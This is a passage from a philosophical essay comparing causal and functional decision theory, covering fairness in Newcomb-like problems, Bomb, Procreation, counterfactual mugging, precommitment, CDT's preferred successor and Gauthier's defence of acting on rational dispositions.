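The word "essentially" matters, because a predictor may well use an agent's theory as evidence. Suppose she scans the brain of Carl, the causal agent in Yudkowsky and Soares' example, and finds that he follows CDT. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that she treats him unfairly if she leaves box B empty to punish him for following CDT. They think he has no grounds for complaint if she leaves it empty because she infers that he will take both boxes. Carl gets $1,000 either way. Her motive would affect what she does only if he had a causal reason to take one box, such as a friend's promise of $5,000 for doing so. A predictor who cared only about his choice would then fill box B, while one who punished followers of CDT would still leave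 it empty.

Greene's condition and Yudkowsky and Soares' definition sometimes classify problems differently. The mind reader pays people for being disposed to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Her rule refers to an act and not to a theory, so Greene's condition seems to allow her problem. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude it because she rewards behaviour in a different dilemma. Greene's condition is therefore more exact about theories but more permissive about which behaviour can count. He suspects that no theory does best in every problem that meets his conditions.

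### Acting differently from a copy

Yudkowsky and Soares raise a harder case in a footnote. Someone has a copy of Fiona, their agent who follows functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. Fiona always loses this game, but Carl, who follows causal decision theory, might win.

Suppose each player must press a left or a right button and gets $100 for pressing a different one from the copy of Fiona. Whichever button Fiona considers, she supposes that the copy presses the same one. She expects to win nothing either way, so she breaks the tie by pressing left, and so does the copy. If Carl knows how Fiona breaks ties, he presses right and collects $100.

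The rule is the same for everyone and doesn't mention the player's theory. Greene doesn't discuss this game, but his condition seems to allow it. Yudkowsky and Soares say that it is intuitively unfair to Fiona, and that we should compare her result with Carl's in a game against a copy of Carl, where he would always lose too. But they don't know a principled, general way to convert a problem that is unfair to one theory into the matching problem for another, or whether a matching problem always exists. They see this as one of the obstacles to defining fairness formally. They still want a formal definition, because it would let them test more systematically whether FDT does best in all fair problems.

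A causal theorist may not share their intuition. The copy pressed left, so the right button was worth $100 to both Fiona and Carl, but only Carl pressed it. By the standard that causal theorists apply to Newcomb's problem, the two players had the same opportunity. A functional theorist answers that the right button was never worth $100 to Fiona, because if her decision function had output "right", the copy would have pressed right too.

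In Newcomb's problem, the two sides trade positions. The causal theorist says that the two-boxer never had a chance at the million, and the functional theorist says that she did. Both judge whether an agent had a fair chance by asking what she would have received if she had chosen differently, but they disagree about the answer.

Until fairness is formally defined, we also have to decide by intuition which defeats count. Yudkowsky and Soares report that they haven't been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses to a rival. That is some evidence for their claim, but it is weakened because a problem can look unfair simply because FDT loses in it.

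Supporters of similar theories have argued over this danger. In one variant of Newcomb's problem, the agent has so much more computing power than the predictor that she can work out the forecast before choosing. Such theories seem to handle this variant badly, because an agent who has worked out the forecast is strongly tempted to treat it as settled and take both boxes, and even a weak predictor may foresee that and leave box B empty. When someone suggested that the problem was unfair, one supporter objected that a theory could probably solve it without doing worse on other problems. He saw little point in a definition of fairness that excluded it, unless the aim was to excuse theories from solving certain problems.

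### Two cases against functional decision theory

A commenter on Schwarz's post proposed a case that raises the same difficulty as the copy game. In Schwarz's reconstruction, Alice pays Fred $20 on Monday and asks for $9 back on Friday, which he can safely refuse. But she convinces him that before paying, she worked out what FDT would recommend on Friday. It recommended returning the $9, which amused her so much that she paid him $20. If it had recommended refusing, she would have paid only $10.

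If Fred follows FDT, he compares $20 − $9 = $11 for returning the money with $10 for refusing, so he returns it. If he follows CDT, he keeps all $20. Alice consults FDT whatever theory Fred follows, so he ends up $9 richer by following CDT than by following FDT. The commenter thought the case was fair by any normal definition, since Alice's behaviour doesn't depend on Fred's theory. Schwarz cites it as a case in which CDT's followers do better.

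In his own example, Procreation, a man is deciding whether to have children, which he knows would make his life miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. He would much rather exist miserably than not exist. If he follows FDT, he considers what would be true if FDT recommended against having children. His father might well have had none, and he might not exist, so he has children. A follower of CDT has none and lives much better.

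For illustration, suppose a good life is worth 100, a miserable life 60 and no life 0. Suppose also that there is a 50% chance that the father faced this choice as a follower of FDT, and that otherwise he would have had children anyway. The functional theorist then values having children at 60 and not having them at 0.5 × 100 = 50. The causal theorist exists whatever he does, so he values having children at 60 and not having them at 100.

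In January 2019 a commenter objected that the case is impossible. If every man in the line follows FDT and has children only to secure his own existence, someone must have come first, and he had no such reason. Schwarz replied that he meant the case to be probabilistic, and therefore possible. Another commenter argued in October 2022 that the father's existence, unlike the son's, didn't depend on his own choice, so the father would have chosen not to have children. Schwarz answered that the son needs only a reason to believe that his father faced the same choice. He said he was willing to be corrected, but wanted to see FDT properly applied rather than "hand-wavy remarks about entanglement".

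Schwarz's answer makes the case possible, but the case may still be unfair, because Yudkowsky and Soares also require the agent's beliefs to be accurate. So the father must really have had a good chance of facing the same choice, with the same uncertainty about his own father. The case could meet this requirement if the family line is long and nobody in it knows whether he comes first.

In January 2022, a commenter made a better objection, that the two men face different problems because the causal theorist chooses between a good life and a miserable one, and the functional theorist between a miserable life and none. A causal theorist won't accept this description, because to him both men already exist and both could have the good life. The description is correct only if we make suppositions the way FDT does. But the objection also suggests the remedy of letting each man's father follow the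 *son's* theory, much as Yudkowsky and Soares would have Carl play against his own copy.

With that change, FDT's followers still get 60. The fathers who follow CDT have no children, so half of the causal sons never exist. The other half live well, so the average is 0.5 × 100 = 50. If we change Alice's case in the same way, so that she consults Fred's own theory, she pays the causal Fred $10 because she foresees that he would keep the $9.

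| | Payoff depends on what FDT recommends | Payoff depends on what the agent's own theory recommends |
|---|---|---|
| Acting differently from a copy | FDT $0, CDT $100 | FDT $0, CDT $0 |
| Alice's request | FDT $11, CDT $20 | FDT $11, CDT $10 |
| Procreation | FDT 60, CDT 100 | FDT 60, CDT 50 |

CDT's followers do better than FDT's in every row of the middle column but in no row of the last column. A functional theorist will call only the last column fair, because there each agent's payoff depends on the output of his own decision function. A causal theorist can reply that the middle column is the better comparison, because there both agents face the same circumstances and differ only in how they choose.

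Schwarz said he couldn't see any meaningful statistical sense in which FDT's followers do better in Procreation. They do better by the average of 50, but only because it counts sons who never exist. Greene's approach wouldn't count them either. He says when an agent's theory can't have affected a forecast, for instance because the forecast came before the agent was born, we are studying what produces agents, not how rationally they decide. A father's choice to have a son also comes before the son's theory can affect anything.

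### Can fairness be defined neutrally?

Schwarz objects that a causal theorist won't call even Newcomb's problem fair, because the agent can't affect what is in the box. If taken literally, this objection would make almost every problem unfair. Whether someone stays dry depends on the weather as well as on whether she takes an umbrella, and nobody calls that unfair. The causal theorist's complaint has to be, more specifically, that the predictor fills the box for one-boxers and leaves it empty for two-boxers, whereas rain falls alike on followers of every theory.

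One forum writer has attempted a two-part formal definition of fairness, but admits that it has significant problems. An environment is fair if everyone's payoffs depend only on everyone's acts, and possibly on chance. An agent is fair if her behaviour depends only on how likely she thinks particular agents are to act in particular ways. By this definition, the demon who kills CDT's followers isn't fair. Newcomb's predictor is fair if we treat her as another agent, because she responds only to how likely the player is to take one box.

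A follower of FDT doesn't seem to be a fair agent either. In a prisoner's dilemma, she cooperates with her psychological twin, who she is confident will cooperate, but she would defect against a saint who was just as certain to cooperate whatever anyone else did. She treats them differently because only the twin shares her decision function. A causal theorist who plays against her could therefore complain that she treats opponents according to how they decide. In a similar discussion, a sceptic objected to claiming that such a theory does best in fair problems while excluding games against its followers. He compared this to holding a race for tortoises and declaring a hare the best racer because it can beat them all.

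Another proposal, from the commenter who criticised Procreation in October 2022, is to write each thought experiment as a program, like a software test, that takes a strategy and returns a score. A decision theory passes if the strategy it recommends gets the highest possible score. The commenter claimed that FDT passes all such tests and its rivals don't. Schwarz replied that FDT is still only a sketch, and that someone has to decide what counts as passing. Schwarz thinks FDT fails every test in his own post.

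A programmer writing a program to score strategies in Newcomb's problem could give the strategy to both the player and the predictor, in which case one-boxing would score higher, or treat the contents of the box as a separate input, in which case two-boxing would. In the twin's dilemma, she would have to decide whether to give the strategy to one prisoner or both. Any of these programs could assign scores without referring to a decision theory, so all of them could be fair in the sense that payoffs depend only on acts and policies. But to choose between them, the programmer must already have decided what varies with the agent's choice, which is what the theories disagree about.

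A causal theorist could still accept one definition of fairness. Under it, a fair problem may let the agent's disposition to choose *cause* differences in her payoff, for instance by influencing a forecast, but the theory behind that disposition must make no further difference. Newcomb's problem is fair by this definition, as are the transparent boxes, Parfit's hitchhiker and mechanical blackmail, so long as the agent's disposition is already in place when the predictor examines it. The definition uses only ordinary causation and excludes problems in which a demon punishes agents for following a particular theory. A causal theorist can therefore admit that FDT's followers do better than CDT's in some fair problems.

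A defender of causal decision theory can still reply that agents in a fair problem may have unequal opportunities by the time they choose. So the restriction to fair problems keeps examples about murderous demons from counting against agent success as a standard, but it gives her no reason to judge acts by that standard.

This causal definition also doesn't favour FDT over the version of CDT that selects policies, which does as well as FDT in both of Newcomb's problems. The two theories disagree about the psychological twin problem, but there FDT's success can't be attributed to a single agent under the definition, because neither prisoner's disposition causes the other's choice.

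## Scoring policies by expected utility before any evidence

Even if both sides agreed on which problems are fair, they would still have to decide how to score an agent in them. The most exact measure of agent success in the debate, from Demski's reply to MacAskill, is expected utility according to the agent's prior, meaning the probabilities the agent holds before learning which situation she is in.

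### Updateless decision theory

Demski takes this standard from updateless decision theory (UDT), a close relative of FDT that Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An entry on LessWrong, *Updateless Decision Theory*, defines the optimal agent as the one with the best policy, as estimated by her prior beliefs. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, gives the score of a policy f as:

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

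Here E is a course of events, U(E) is its utility, and M(f, E) is the probability of E if the agent implements policy f. She works out the best policy before she observes anything, then responds to each observation with the act that the policy assigns to it.

MacAskill objects that an agent who chooses by prior expected utility would ignore what she learns. Suppose she expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found that she prefers hummus. He thinks that the avocado sandwich has the higher expected utility by her prior, but that she should obviously choose the hummus.

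Demski answers that a policy can assign different acts to different discoveries. Suppose MacAskill was initially 70% confident that he would prefer avocado to hummus. Suppose also that the sandwich he prefers is worth 10 to him and the other is worth 6. Always choosing avocado then has a prior expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 = 8.8. Choosing whichever he turns out to prefer has one of 10, so under the best policy he eats the hummus if he discovers he prefers it.

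This answer works because his policy doesn't affect what he will discover about his tastes. In such cases, we score a policy by multiplying the probability of each possible observation by the expected utility of the assigned act given that observation, then adding the results. The agent maximises this total by choosing the best act for each observation separately, as she would if she simply updated on her evidence. But when a predictor responds to her policy, changing her response to an observation can change how likely she is to make that observation. The best policy may then include an act that is worse, given the observation, than some alternative.

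UDT's followers always do best by this measure, because UDT tells them to choose the policy that does best by it. CDT's followers also do best if we score acts by their expected causal consequences given present evidence. Demski seems well aware of this. His stated aim is mainly to show that one can coherently call FDT's choices optimal, even if some people reject the standard he uses. He succeeds, and this answers much of MacAskill's complaint about vagueness. But a causal theorist can accept that a policy is best under the prior and still ask why it should govern her choice once she knows more.

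Demski also describes the disagreement in terms of single-player games. We can require only that a strategy have the highest expected payoff from the start of the game, as UDT does, or also require that it be the best way to continue from every later position, as CDT does. He thinks this framework can't represent an unfair problem, so it needs no separate definition of fairness. But he concedes that it doesn't cover games with several players or uncertainty about logic and mathematics, and so it doesn't settle what to do about a psychological twin.

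### Bomb

MacAskill uses a case called Bomb to show how bad the best policy can look to someone who already has the evidence. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Right is empty and costs $100 to take. Left contains a live bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death.

A long-dead predictor simulated the agent to forecast whether she would take Left or Right. It forecast Right, so it put a bomb in Left and wrote a note explaining the forecast and the bomb. If it had forecast Left, it would have kept that box empty. The predictor errs only once in a trillion trillion (10²⁴) cases. The agent is the last person in the universe and has a happy life. She knows that nobody will predict her choices again, so she can't justify taking Left by its effect on later predictions.

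Suppose that the predictor forecasts what she would do on finding the bomb and the note, and that she would take Left if she found it empty. Before the forecast, her two policies compare as follows:

| Response to the bomb | Forecast correct | Forecast wrong | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take Left | $0 | death | 10⁻²⁴ × the cost of death |
| Take Right | $100 | $0 | just under $100 |

Taking Left is therefore the better policy unless burning to death is worse for her than losing about $10²⁶, roughly a trillion times the world's annual economic output. People who cross a road to buy coffee accept a much larger risk of death for much less than $100.

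But once she has read the note, Left means certain death and Right costs $100. CDT and EDT recommend Right, while FDT recommends Left, as it recommends refusing to pay in mechanical blackmail. MacAskill finds this much more implausible than the worst recommendations of the other two theories.

One commenter thought the example exploited people's poor judgement about tiny probabilities of terrible outcomes, and suggested replacing the bomb with a $1,000 fine and making the predictor less reliable. If the predictor errs 1% of the time, a policy of taking Left costs $10 on average and a policy of taking Right costs $99. Someone who can see that Left carries the fine still saves $900 by taking Right. This version is less shocking, but a causal theorist will still think taking Left is a mistake.

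Another commenter said that the agent is more likely to be misinformed about the predictor than to be facing such a rare error. Suppose she values her life at $10 million and thinks there is a 1 in 100,000 chance that someone would put a bomb in Left whatever she was going to do. That possibility adds $100 to the expected cost of taking Left, which is enough to cancel the policy's advantage. Such doubts may explain some of the resistance to taking Left, but MacAskill's description of the case rules them out.

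Demski says that someone who objects to taking Left is like a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one in his favour, lost, and complains that the bet was irrational. Another defender compares the objection to calling people morons for boarding a plane that later crashed. But the gambler and the passengers had to choose before they knew the result. Someone who learns at the gate that her plane is going to crash shouldn't board it, however safe flying is in general. The agent in Bomb likewise learns about the bomb while she can still take Right.

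A functional theorist can reply that only people who would take Left even then get the good odds. That is true, and it explains why someone might want to be such a person before the predictor examines her, but not yet why she should take Left afterwards.

### How the agent got there

Demski thinks MacAskill has described only part of the decision problem. In Demski's view, anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind a well-specified way of predictably putting agents into it, which he calls the problem's "construction". He thinks we should judge agents by how well they deal with the whole construction. In Bomb, the construction includes the simulation, the forecast and the very likely outcome in which someone who would take Left finds the box empty.

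Asking for a construction is reasonable if we want to compare average winnings, since we can't calculate them without knowing how often agents end up in each situation. But a causal theorist thinks a decision problem is complete once we have specified the agent's options, utilities and present probabilities. On this view, how the agent reached her situation matters only as evidence about what that situation is.

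Demski acknowledges this difference. If we told an agent only that Left would kill her and Right would cost $100, CDT and EDT would treat her problem like Bomb, while FDT would treat it very differently. So his demand for a construction is part of what the two sides disagree about. Schwarz wants to compare theories without regard to how problems arise.

MacAskill also doesn't say what the simulated agent in Bomb sees. A commenter on *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* considers two possibilities.

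If the simulation sees no bomb, it will take Left, as anyone would, and the predictor will almost always leave Left empty. How the agent would respond to a bomb then has no effect on the forecast. Her best policy under the prior is to take Left if it is empty and Right if Left has a bomb, at an expected cost of 10⁻²⁴ × $100. UDT therefore recommends taking Right when she sees the bomb, as CDT and EDT do.

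If the simulation does see a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is real or simulated. Suppose she cares about herself and not about her copies. If she is the simulation, she will stop existing as soon as she chooses, so her choice makes no difference to her. If she is real, Left will kill her, so she should take Right.

The commenter said that UDT can't give this answer, because it assigns utilities to histories of the world without marking which person in them is "me". Another reader replied that even a selfish person would want to bind herself to take Left before opening her eyes. The commenter agreed, but didn't know what to tell someone who pointed out that she had made no such commitment. The other reader then accepted that it would be rational for her to take Right.

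A third commenter thought that the agent should take Left in this version because she is almost certainly the simulation. But she is almost certainly the simulation only if she is disposed to take Left, since the real agent will then almost never see a bomb. If she is disposed to take Right, the real agent will almost always see a bomb too, so she is about as likely to be real as simulated.

A simulation that takes Left *causes* the predictor to leave the box empty. A causal theorist who thought she was almost certainly a simulation, and who cared about the real agent, could therefore take Left without judging policies by their expected utility before any evidence. The third commenter thought the agent should take Right if the predictor used a method other than simulation and she knew that the forecast was Right.

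### Is Guaranteed Payoffs neutral?

MacAskill uses Bomb to defend Guaranteed Payoffs, his principle that an agent who is certain what each act would yield should choose the act with the best outcome. He thinks we don't need any form of expected utility theory to see this. If someone objects that nobody should be completely certain of anything about the world, he replies that an agent is certain of whatever belongs to her evidence, and that a similar principle for near-certainty would also work.

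Several commenters thought the principle assumed CDT. EDT also satisfies it, because, like CDT, it tells an agent to update on her evidence and ignore states she has ruled out. When no uncertainty remains, the principle therefore judges her act by how well that act turns out. This makes it neutral between CDT and EDT, but not between them and a theory that judges policies by their expected utility under the prior.

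Guaranteed Payoffs also has drawbacks. It forbids paying the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker, since the agent is already safe in the city. One commenter describes someone who cares about honesty and doesn't want her silence to be taken as a confession if she ever commits a crime. She therefore has to refuse to answer questions even when she is innocent. If she expects more questions in the future, she has a causal reason to refuse, but if she expects none, Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to say that she is innocent.

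A commenter who had edited Soares and Levinstein's paper offers a case with lower stakes. A good predictor lets the agent bet on a fair coin. If she wins, she gets $2, but only if the predictor forecast that she would have paid $1 had she lost. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $2 − 0.5 × $1 = $0.50 on average, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. But once she has lost, Guaranteed Payoffs requires her to keep her dollar.

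The commenter thinks the principle has a serious fault because it stops her from cooperating with the version of herself who would have won. But the commenter admits that moving from considering what an act affects to considering everything connected with it needs some justification, and says the case for this hasn't been as compelling as it should be.

So a causal theorist can't refute FDT with Guaranteed Payoffs, but the principle does show that if she accepted the prior as her standard, she would have to let probabilities she knows are out of date override a certain gain.

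### Which prior?

The bet on the coin also shows that choosing among policies isn't enough to get UDT's recommendations. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks for a case in which an agent who evaluates policies using all her information would choose differently from one who evaluates them by a prior. Demski suggests counterfactual mugging, a problem with much the same structure as the bet. If the agent already knows that she lost the toss, a policy of paying looks like a certain loss of $1. It looks good only if she evaluates it as though she didn't know the result.

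This raises the question of what else she should pretend not to know. Demski refers both to an agent's "own prior" and to the prior for the decision problem. These are easy to conflate in a textbook example, where the description of the case supplies the probabilities. Outside textbooks they can differ, and the verdict may depend on which we use.

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, develops a theory of this kind without mentioning FDT or UDT. His "cohesive decision theory" tells an agent to do what she would have bound herself to do at the outset, even if she never had the chance to bind herself. It ranks comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem, by their cohesive expected utility:

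CoEU(CS) = Σ ic(w : CS) × iu(w)

Here CS is a strategy, w is a possible world, ic is the agent's initial credences (probabilities), and iu is her initial utilities. The colon marks a connection between strategy and world that can be read causally or evidentially.

Elsewhere in the paper, Meacham imagines someone who at first values only the happiness of sentient beings and later comes to value only money. By this formula, she should go on promoting happiness. He also gives a version under which she should pursue money, because it uses her current utilities and averages over what she now thinks her initial credences might have been.

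People often asked Meacham why an agent should do what seems reasonable by her initial credences rather than her current ones. He replies that if "reasonable" means what standard decision theory prescribes, the question assumes that standard decision theory is correct. He says that giving intuitively correct prescriptions would justify his theory. Intuitions could support a theory like FDT in the same way, without assuming that theories should be judged by how their followers fare. But if intuitive verdicts count in FDT's favour in some cases, they must count against it in cases like Bomb.

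Meacham admits that his theory has counterintuitive results. Its evidential version recommends taking one box even when both are transparent. It also recommends that an alcoholic go to a bar whose atmosphere she likes, although she expects to give in and drink. It does so because the formula scores each strategy on the assumption that she will stick to it, and the best strategy is to go and not drink.

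He considers three readings of "initial credences". They might be the first credences the agent ever had, but he finds it arbitrary to give those a special role. They might be her "ur-priors", which are the credences she ought to have if she had no evidence. Or they might be the initial credences of an ideal person in her situation. He prefers ur-priors to first credences, but it isn't clear that everyone should have the same ur-priors. Objective Bayesians think everyone should, while subjective Bayesians allow them to differ from person to person.

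Greene argues that ur-priors create a problem. If we read the formula evidentially, the theory recommends not smoking in the smoking lesion problem, so he thinks we must read it causally. But suppose the prediction in Newcomb's problem is made at noon on July 1st, 2017. A one-boxing strategy can cause a favourable prediction only if the agent adopts it before then. So she has to ask how likely it is, given no evidence, that she is located before that time.

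If the predictor is almost perfect, one-boxing gains her about $999,000 if she is located before the prediction and costs her $1,000 if she is located after it. One-boxing is then the better strategy only if her probability of being located before the prediction is above 0.001. If the prize in box B were $10,000, that probability would have to be above 0.1. Greene says such probabilities seem vague or impossible to specify. He adds that changing the prize or the date can change the theory's advice, even though a theory that recommends one-boxing would still make its followers richer.

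Greene suggests that FDT might avoid this problem because it evaluates options by what would follow if the agent's decision function had a different output, not by what a strategy would cause from a particular point in time. But causal theorists don't accept that kind of supposition as a guide to choice. If the theory uses only causal suppositions, which they do accept, its advice about Newcomb's problem depends on a probability that nobody knows how to set.

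Going back only to the moment before the agent learned the decisive fact may not avoid the need for ur-priors. In Bomb, she may learn about the predictor and the bomb from the same note, in which case she never knew how the predictor worked without also knowing its forecast. A defender would have to construct that point of view for her. Her real earlier beliefs are a poor substitute, since as a child she may have been badly misinformed about almost everything. If we give her younger self better information, we have to decide which facts to include, and including the forecast would change the answer.

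*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) offers a different reason to care about earlier probabilities. It treats following recommendations like FDT's as something like cooperating with one's past self, rather than as part of decision theory. A causal theorist could accept this and keep her view of which acts are rational. A commenter on the post made a related objection, that the reframing concedes the dispute over what "rational" means. The reframing also can't justify following a prior that no past self held.

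Defenders of these theories know that the choice of prior is a problem. In *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*, Demski asks which prior UDT should use and how much information it should leave out. He wonders whether realistic agents have a prior at all, or only a series of partly coherent states of belief. He also says it is reasonable to think updatelessness is "doomed", in which case people who want to pay up in counterfactual mugging will need another justification for paying.

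## Judging causal decision theory by its own standard

A causal theorist can see the advantage of being a one-boxer without setting aside anything she knows. Until the predictor has examined her, her disposition to choose is one of the causes of what goes into the box, and under CDT she should care about causes. If a defender of FDT could show from this that she should take one box, he would have an argument from premises she already accepts.

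### Binding herself in advance

Suppose she knows she will face Newcomb's problem next week, and the predictor hasn't examined her yet. Someone offers her a contract that forces her to take one box. Signing raises her expected winnings from $11,000 to $990,000, because the predictor will very probably foresee that she takes one box. Under CDT, she should therefore pay up to $979,000 for the contract. In Parfit's hitchhiker, a contract to pay the driver would cut her expected loss from $990,000 to $10,990, so it is worth $979,010 to her while she is still in the desert.

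Yudkowsky and Soares compare this with a contract that would stop an agent from smoking in the smoking lesion problem. A causal theorist would gladly sign the contract to take one box but refuse the contract not to smoke, since it wouldn't improve her chance of survival. So she already treats a forecast differently from a lesion, without needing the idea of subjunctive dependence.

But her choice depends on when the contract is offered. An hour after the forecast, the contract to take one box can only cost her $1,000, and she would refuse it for the same reason she refuses the contract not to smoke. She would also refuse a contract to cooperate with a psychological twin who is already in the other room, because cooperating costs her $1,000 whatever the twin does.

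Yudkowsky and Soares need a further premise to get from the contract to the act. They say that if it is rational to precommit to something, it should also be rational to "predictably" behave as though one had. A causal theorist can agree that, before the predictor examines her, it is in her interest to be someone who will predictably behave this way. But the behaviour itself comes after the examination, when it no longer benefits her. Yudkowsky and Soares add that contracts take foresight and money, whereas FDT's followers simply act as they would ideally have committed themselves to act. This is a real advantage of being someone who follows FDT, and causal theorists do not deny it.

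Many people who would take the extra thousand from a transparent box think they should pay the driver in the hitchhiker problem, so that problem may seem to help here. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the two problems have the same structure, since the driver and the predictor both reward people for what they would do once they had the reward. They suspect that people react differently because of how vividly each story presents the money and the danger, or because it feels wrong to betray someone who has saved your life.

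If the moral explanation is right, CDT can recommend paying. An agent who would rather lose $1,000 than break her word to her rescuer has an ordinary causal reason to pay, and the driver will see this. The case tests CDT only if she cares about nothing but money and survival, and then it is much less obvious that she should pay.

### Theories as treatments

Greene offers a reason to look further back than the act while still asking only about causes. His thought experiments, which treat decision theories like drugs on trial, have three steps:

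1. Describe everything in the agent's outlook that bears on the decision, including her probabilities and her beliefs about what causes what.
2. Imagine a situation in which those beliefs are accurate, for instance one where the real chances match her probabilities, and remove any limits on her time and powers of calculation.
3. Work out the average results in that situation, either for different acts or for followers of different theories.

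An experiment that compares theories has to begin when an agent can adopt one, so that it captures all of the theory's effects. The agent's theory then affects the forecast in Newcomb's problem, but not the lesion in the smoking lesion problem. The experiments therefore favour a theory that recommends taking one box and smoking, as FDT does, and they rely only on ordinary causation.

Greene's method also gives a clear answer in a case from Ahmed that is awkward for causal theorists. Death has predicted which of two cities an agent will visit and is waiting for her there. For $1, she can choose the city by tossing a coin, and Death can't predict how it will land. Half of those who pay survive, and nearly all of those who don't pay die, so we want a theory that recommends paying. It is less clear that the *act* of paying does any good, since going to a city after tossing a coin seems to have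 the same effects as going there without tossing one, except that it costs a dollar.

Greene says that a causal theorist should experiment on theories in some contexts and on acts in others. His reason for studying theories here is that false beliefs, bad luck and lack of ability can all keep people from their goals, and it would be odd if rationality were a further hindrance. If we remove all differences in luck, belief and ability, he suggests, the agents who tend to do best should be the most rational. A causal theorist will say that his experiment hasn't removed differences in luck, because agents with different theories still find different amounts of money in front of them.

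Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, rejects much the same thought in Gauthier. Gauthier considered it an advantage of his own view that it made practical rationality less likely to be a curse. Parfit replies that bad reasoning can also benefit people if someone rewards it, but nobody thinks the reward makes the reasoning good. Likewise, he thinks it is no objection to a theory of rational action that irrational action can benefit people.

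Greene also appeals to Thomas Schelling, who recommended judging rules of choice by their results. In one of Schelling's games, two people in separate rooms each say "heads" or "tails" and win a prize if they match. Pairs who chose at random would win half the time, but a large majority of people say "heads", so they win more often. Schelling thought that whatever rule works best here is a rational rule, whether or not anyone can derive it from first principles. This is a good argument against relying only on axioms, but it doesn't favour judging theories rather than acts by their results, because someone who expects her partner to say "heads" has a good causal reason to say it herself.

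The experiments also support only part of FDT. As Greene accepts, a prediction made before the agent was born can't be an effect of the theory she adopts. Under FDT she should take one box in that case too, but in a causal experiment that begins with her adopting a theory, one-boxing gains her nothing and loses her $1,000. The experiments support much less of FDT for an adult who is deciding now which theory to follow, since she can't affect any prediction that already exists.

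### What causal decision theory would put in its place

Soares and Fallenstein (2015), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, work out what an agent that follows CDT would choose if it could rewrite how it decides. In their example, the agent is a program that is about to be copied and will then play a prisoner's dilemma against the copy. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets nothing. Before the copying, a program that follows CDT would turn itself into a cooperator, because the copy would inherit the change and both would get 2 instead of 1. If it could change itself only after the copying, it would choose not to, because the change would no longer affect the other player.

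The same reasoning applies to any decision problem in which others respond to how the agent decides. At the moment of the change, CDT recommends a successor that will always take the action whose causal effects would have looked best from that moment. Arbital, an online wiki, calls this successor "Son of CDT" in its entry of that name. In Newcomb's problem, the successor takes one box if the predictor examines the successor itself, but takes both if the predictor examined the original agent and worked out from her what the successor would be like.

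| | CDT | CDT's preferred successor | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictor examined the agent before the change | two boxes | two boxes | one box |
| Predictor examines the agent after the change | two boxes | one box | one box |

So CDT does recommend that its followers stop following it if they expect to meet predictors, but it doesn't recommend that they follow FDT. Suppose an agent faces two Newcomb's problems. One predictor has already scanned her, and the other will scan her next month. By causal standards, both FDT and the successor that CDT recommends would do far better than CDT in the second problem. But the successor would also get an extra $1,000 in the first, whatever is in the opaque box, so by those standards it is better than FDT by exactly that amount.

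The difference can be much larger. In a case that Soares and Fallenstein call retro blackmail, a researcher has the original source code of a wealthy artificial agent. He can release a virus that will cost each of them $150 million unless the agent pays him $100 million, and he will release it only if he is confident that the agent will pay. The agent can rewrite itself after the researcher has taken the code but before he decides.

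An agent following FDT would make itself refuse, since the researcher will foresee this from the code and leave the agent alone. An agent following CDT would not, because the researcher already has the code, and nothing the agent does now will change what he infers from it. If the CDT agent is sure that he will release the virus, it would even pay up to $49 million to avoid the change, because giving in would be $50 million cheaper than refusing.

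Soares and Fallenstein conclude that an agent who starts with CDT won't reach a satisfactory theory by improving itself. They may be right, but they are no longer judging by CDT's standard. They think it clearly better for the agent to change itself because the researcher's model of the agent would then change itself too. A causal theorist thinks that the agent's choice can't affect what the model does, and that if the model gives in, the agent had better give in as well. Reasoning only about causes can take an agent no further than a version of CDT that selects policies but considers only physical causes, and Soares and Fallenstein grant that this version would still pay the retro blackmailer.

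### From adopting to acting

Even that much would be awkward for a causal theorist if the theory it is rational to adopt also determined which acts are rational. Gauthier held something like this. He was mainly interested in agreements from which everyone gains, such as a pair of promises that each person could profit by breaking. People who can't hide their intentions do better if they are trustworthy, because others will then make agreements with them. Gauthier inferred that it is rational for them to keep a promise even when they know keeping it will be worse for them.

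Parfit tested the inference with a case about threats. Two people live on a desert island, and neither can deceive the other. One regularly threatens to explode a bomb to make the other his slave. She can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and she manages it. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both up unless she gives him a coconut. If an act is rational whenever it comes from a disposition that it was rational to acquire, it is rational for her to keep the coconut, even though she will die as a result.

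Gauthier at first accepted this, but later said she need not stick to a disposition once she knows acquiring it made her life worse. Parfit replied with a changed version of the story, in which the disposition once saved her life, so that on the whole it has been good for her, and a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Gauthier's revised principle still requires her to let herself be killed over a coconut.

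If Gauthier instead says that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it is good for you, he can no longer explain why someone should keep a promise that she could break quickly and in secret, since at that point she would be better off without her trustworthiness. The hitchhiker is in the same position once she reaches the city, because her disposition to pay has already saved her and can now only cost her $1,000.

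According to Greene, Gauthier settled on a more cautious test in *Assure and Threaten* (1994), under which it is rational to carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never committed to it. The hitchhiker passes this test by paying, since without her commitment she would probably have died in the desert. Someone who leaves the thousand after seeing that the transparent box is full also passes.

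Someone who has received the letter in mechanical blackmail fails the test if she refuses to pay, because refusing costs her $1,000,000 and she would have lost only $1,000 if she had never committed herself to refusing. The agent in Bomb fails it by taking Left, because without a commitment to Left she would have taken Right and lost $100. So the best-known defender of the inference eventually gave it up in exactly the cases where FDT's advice is hardest to accept.

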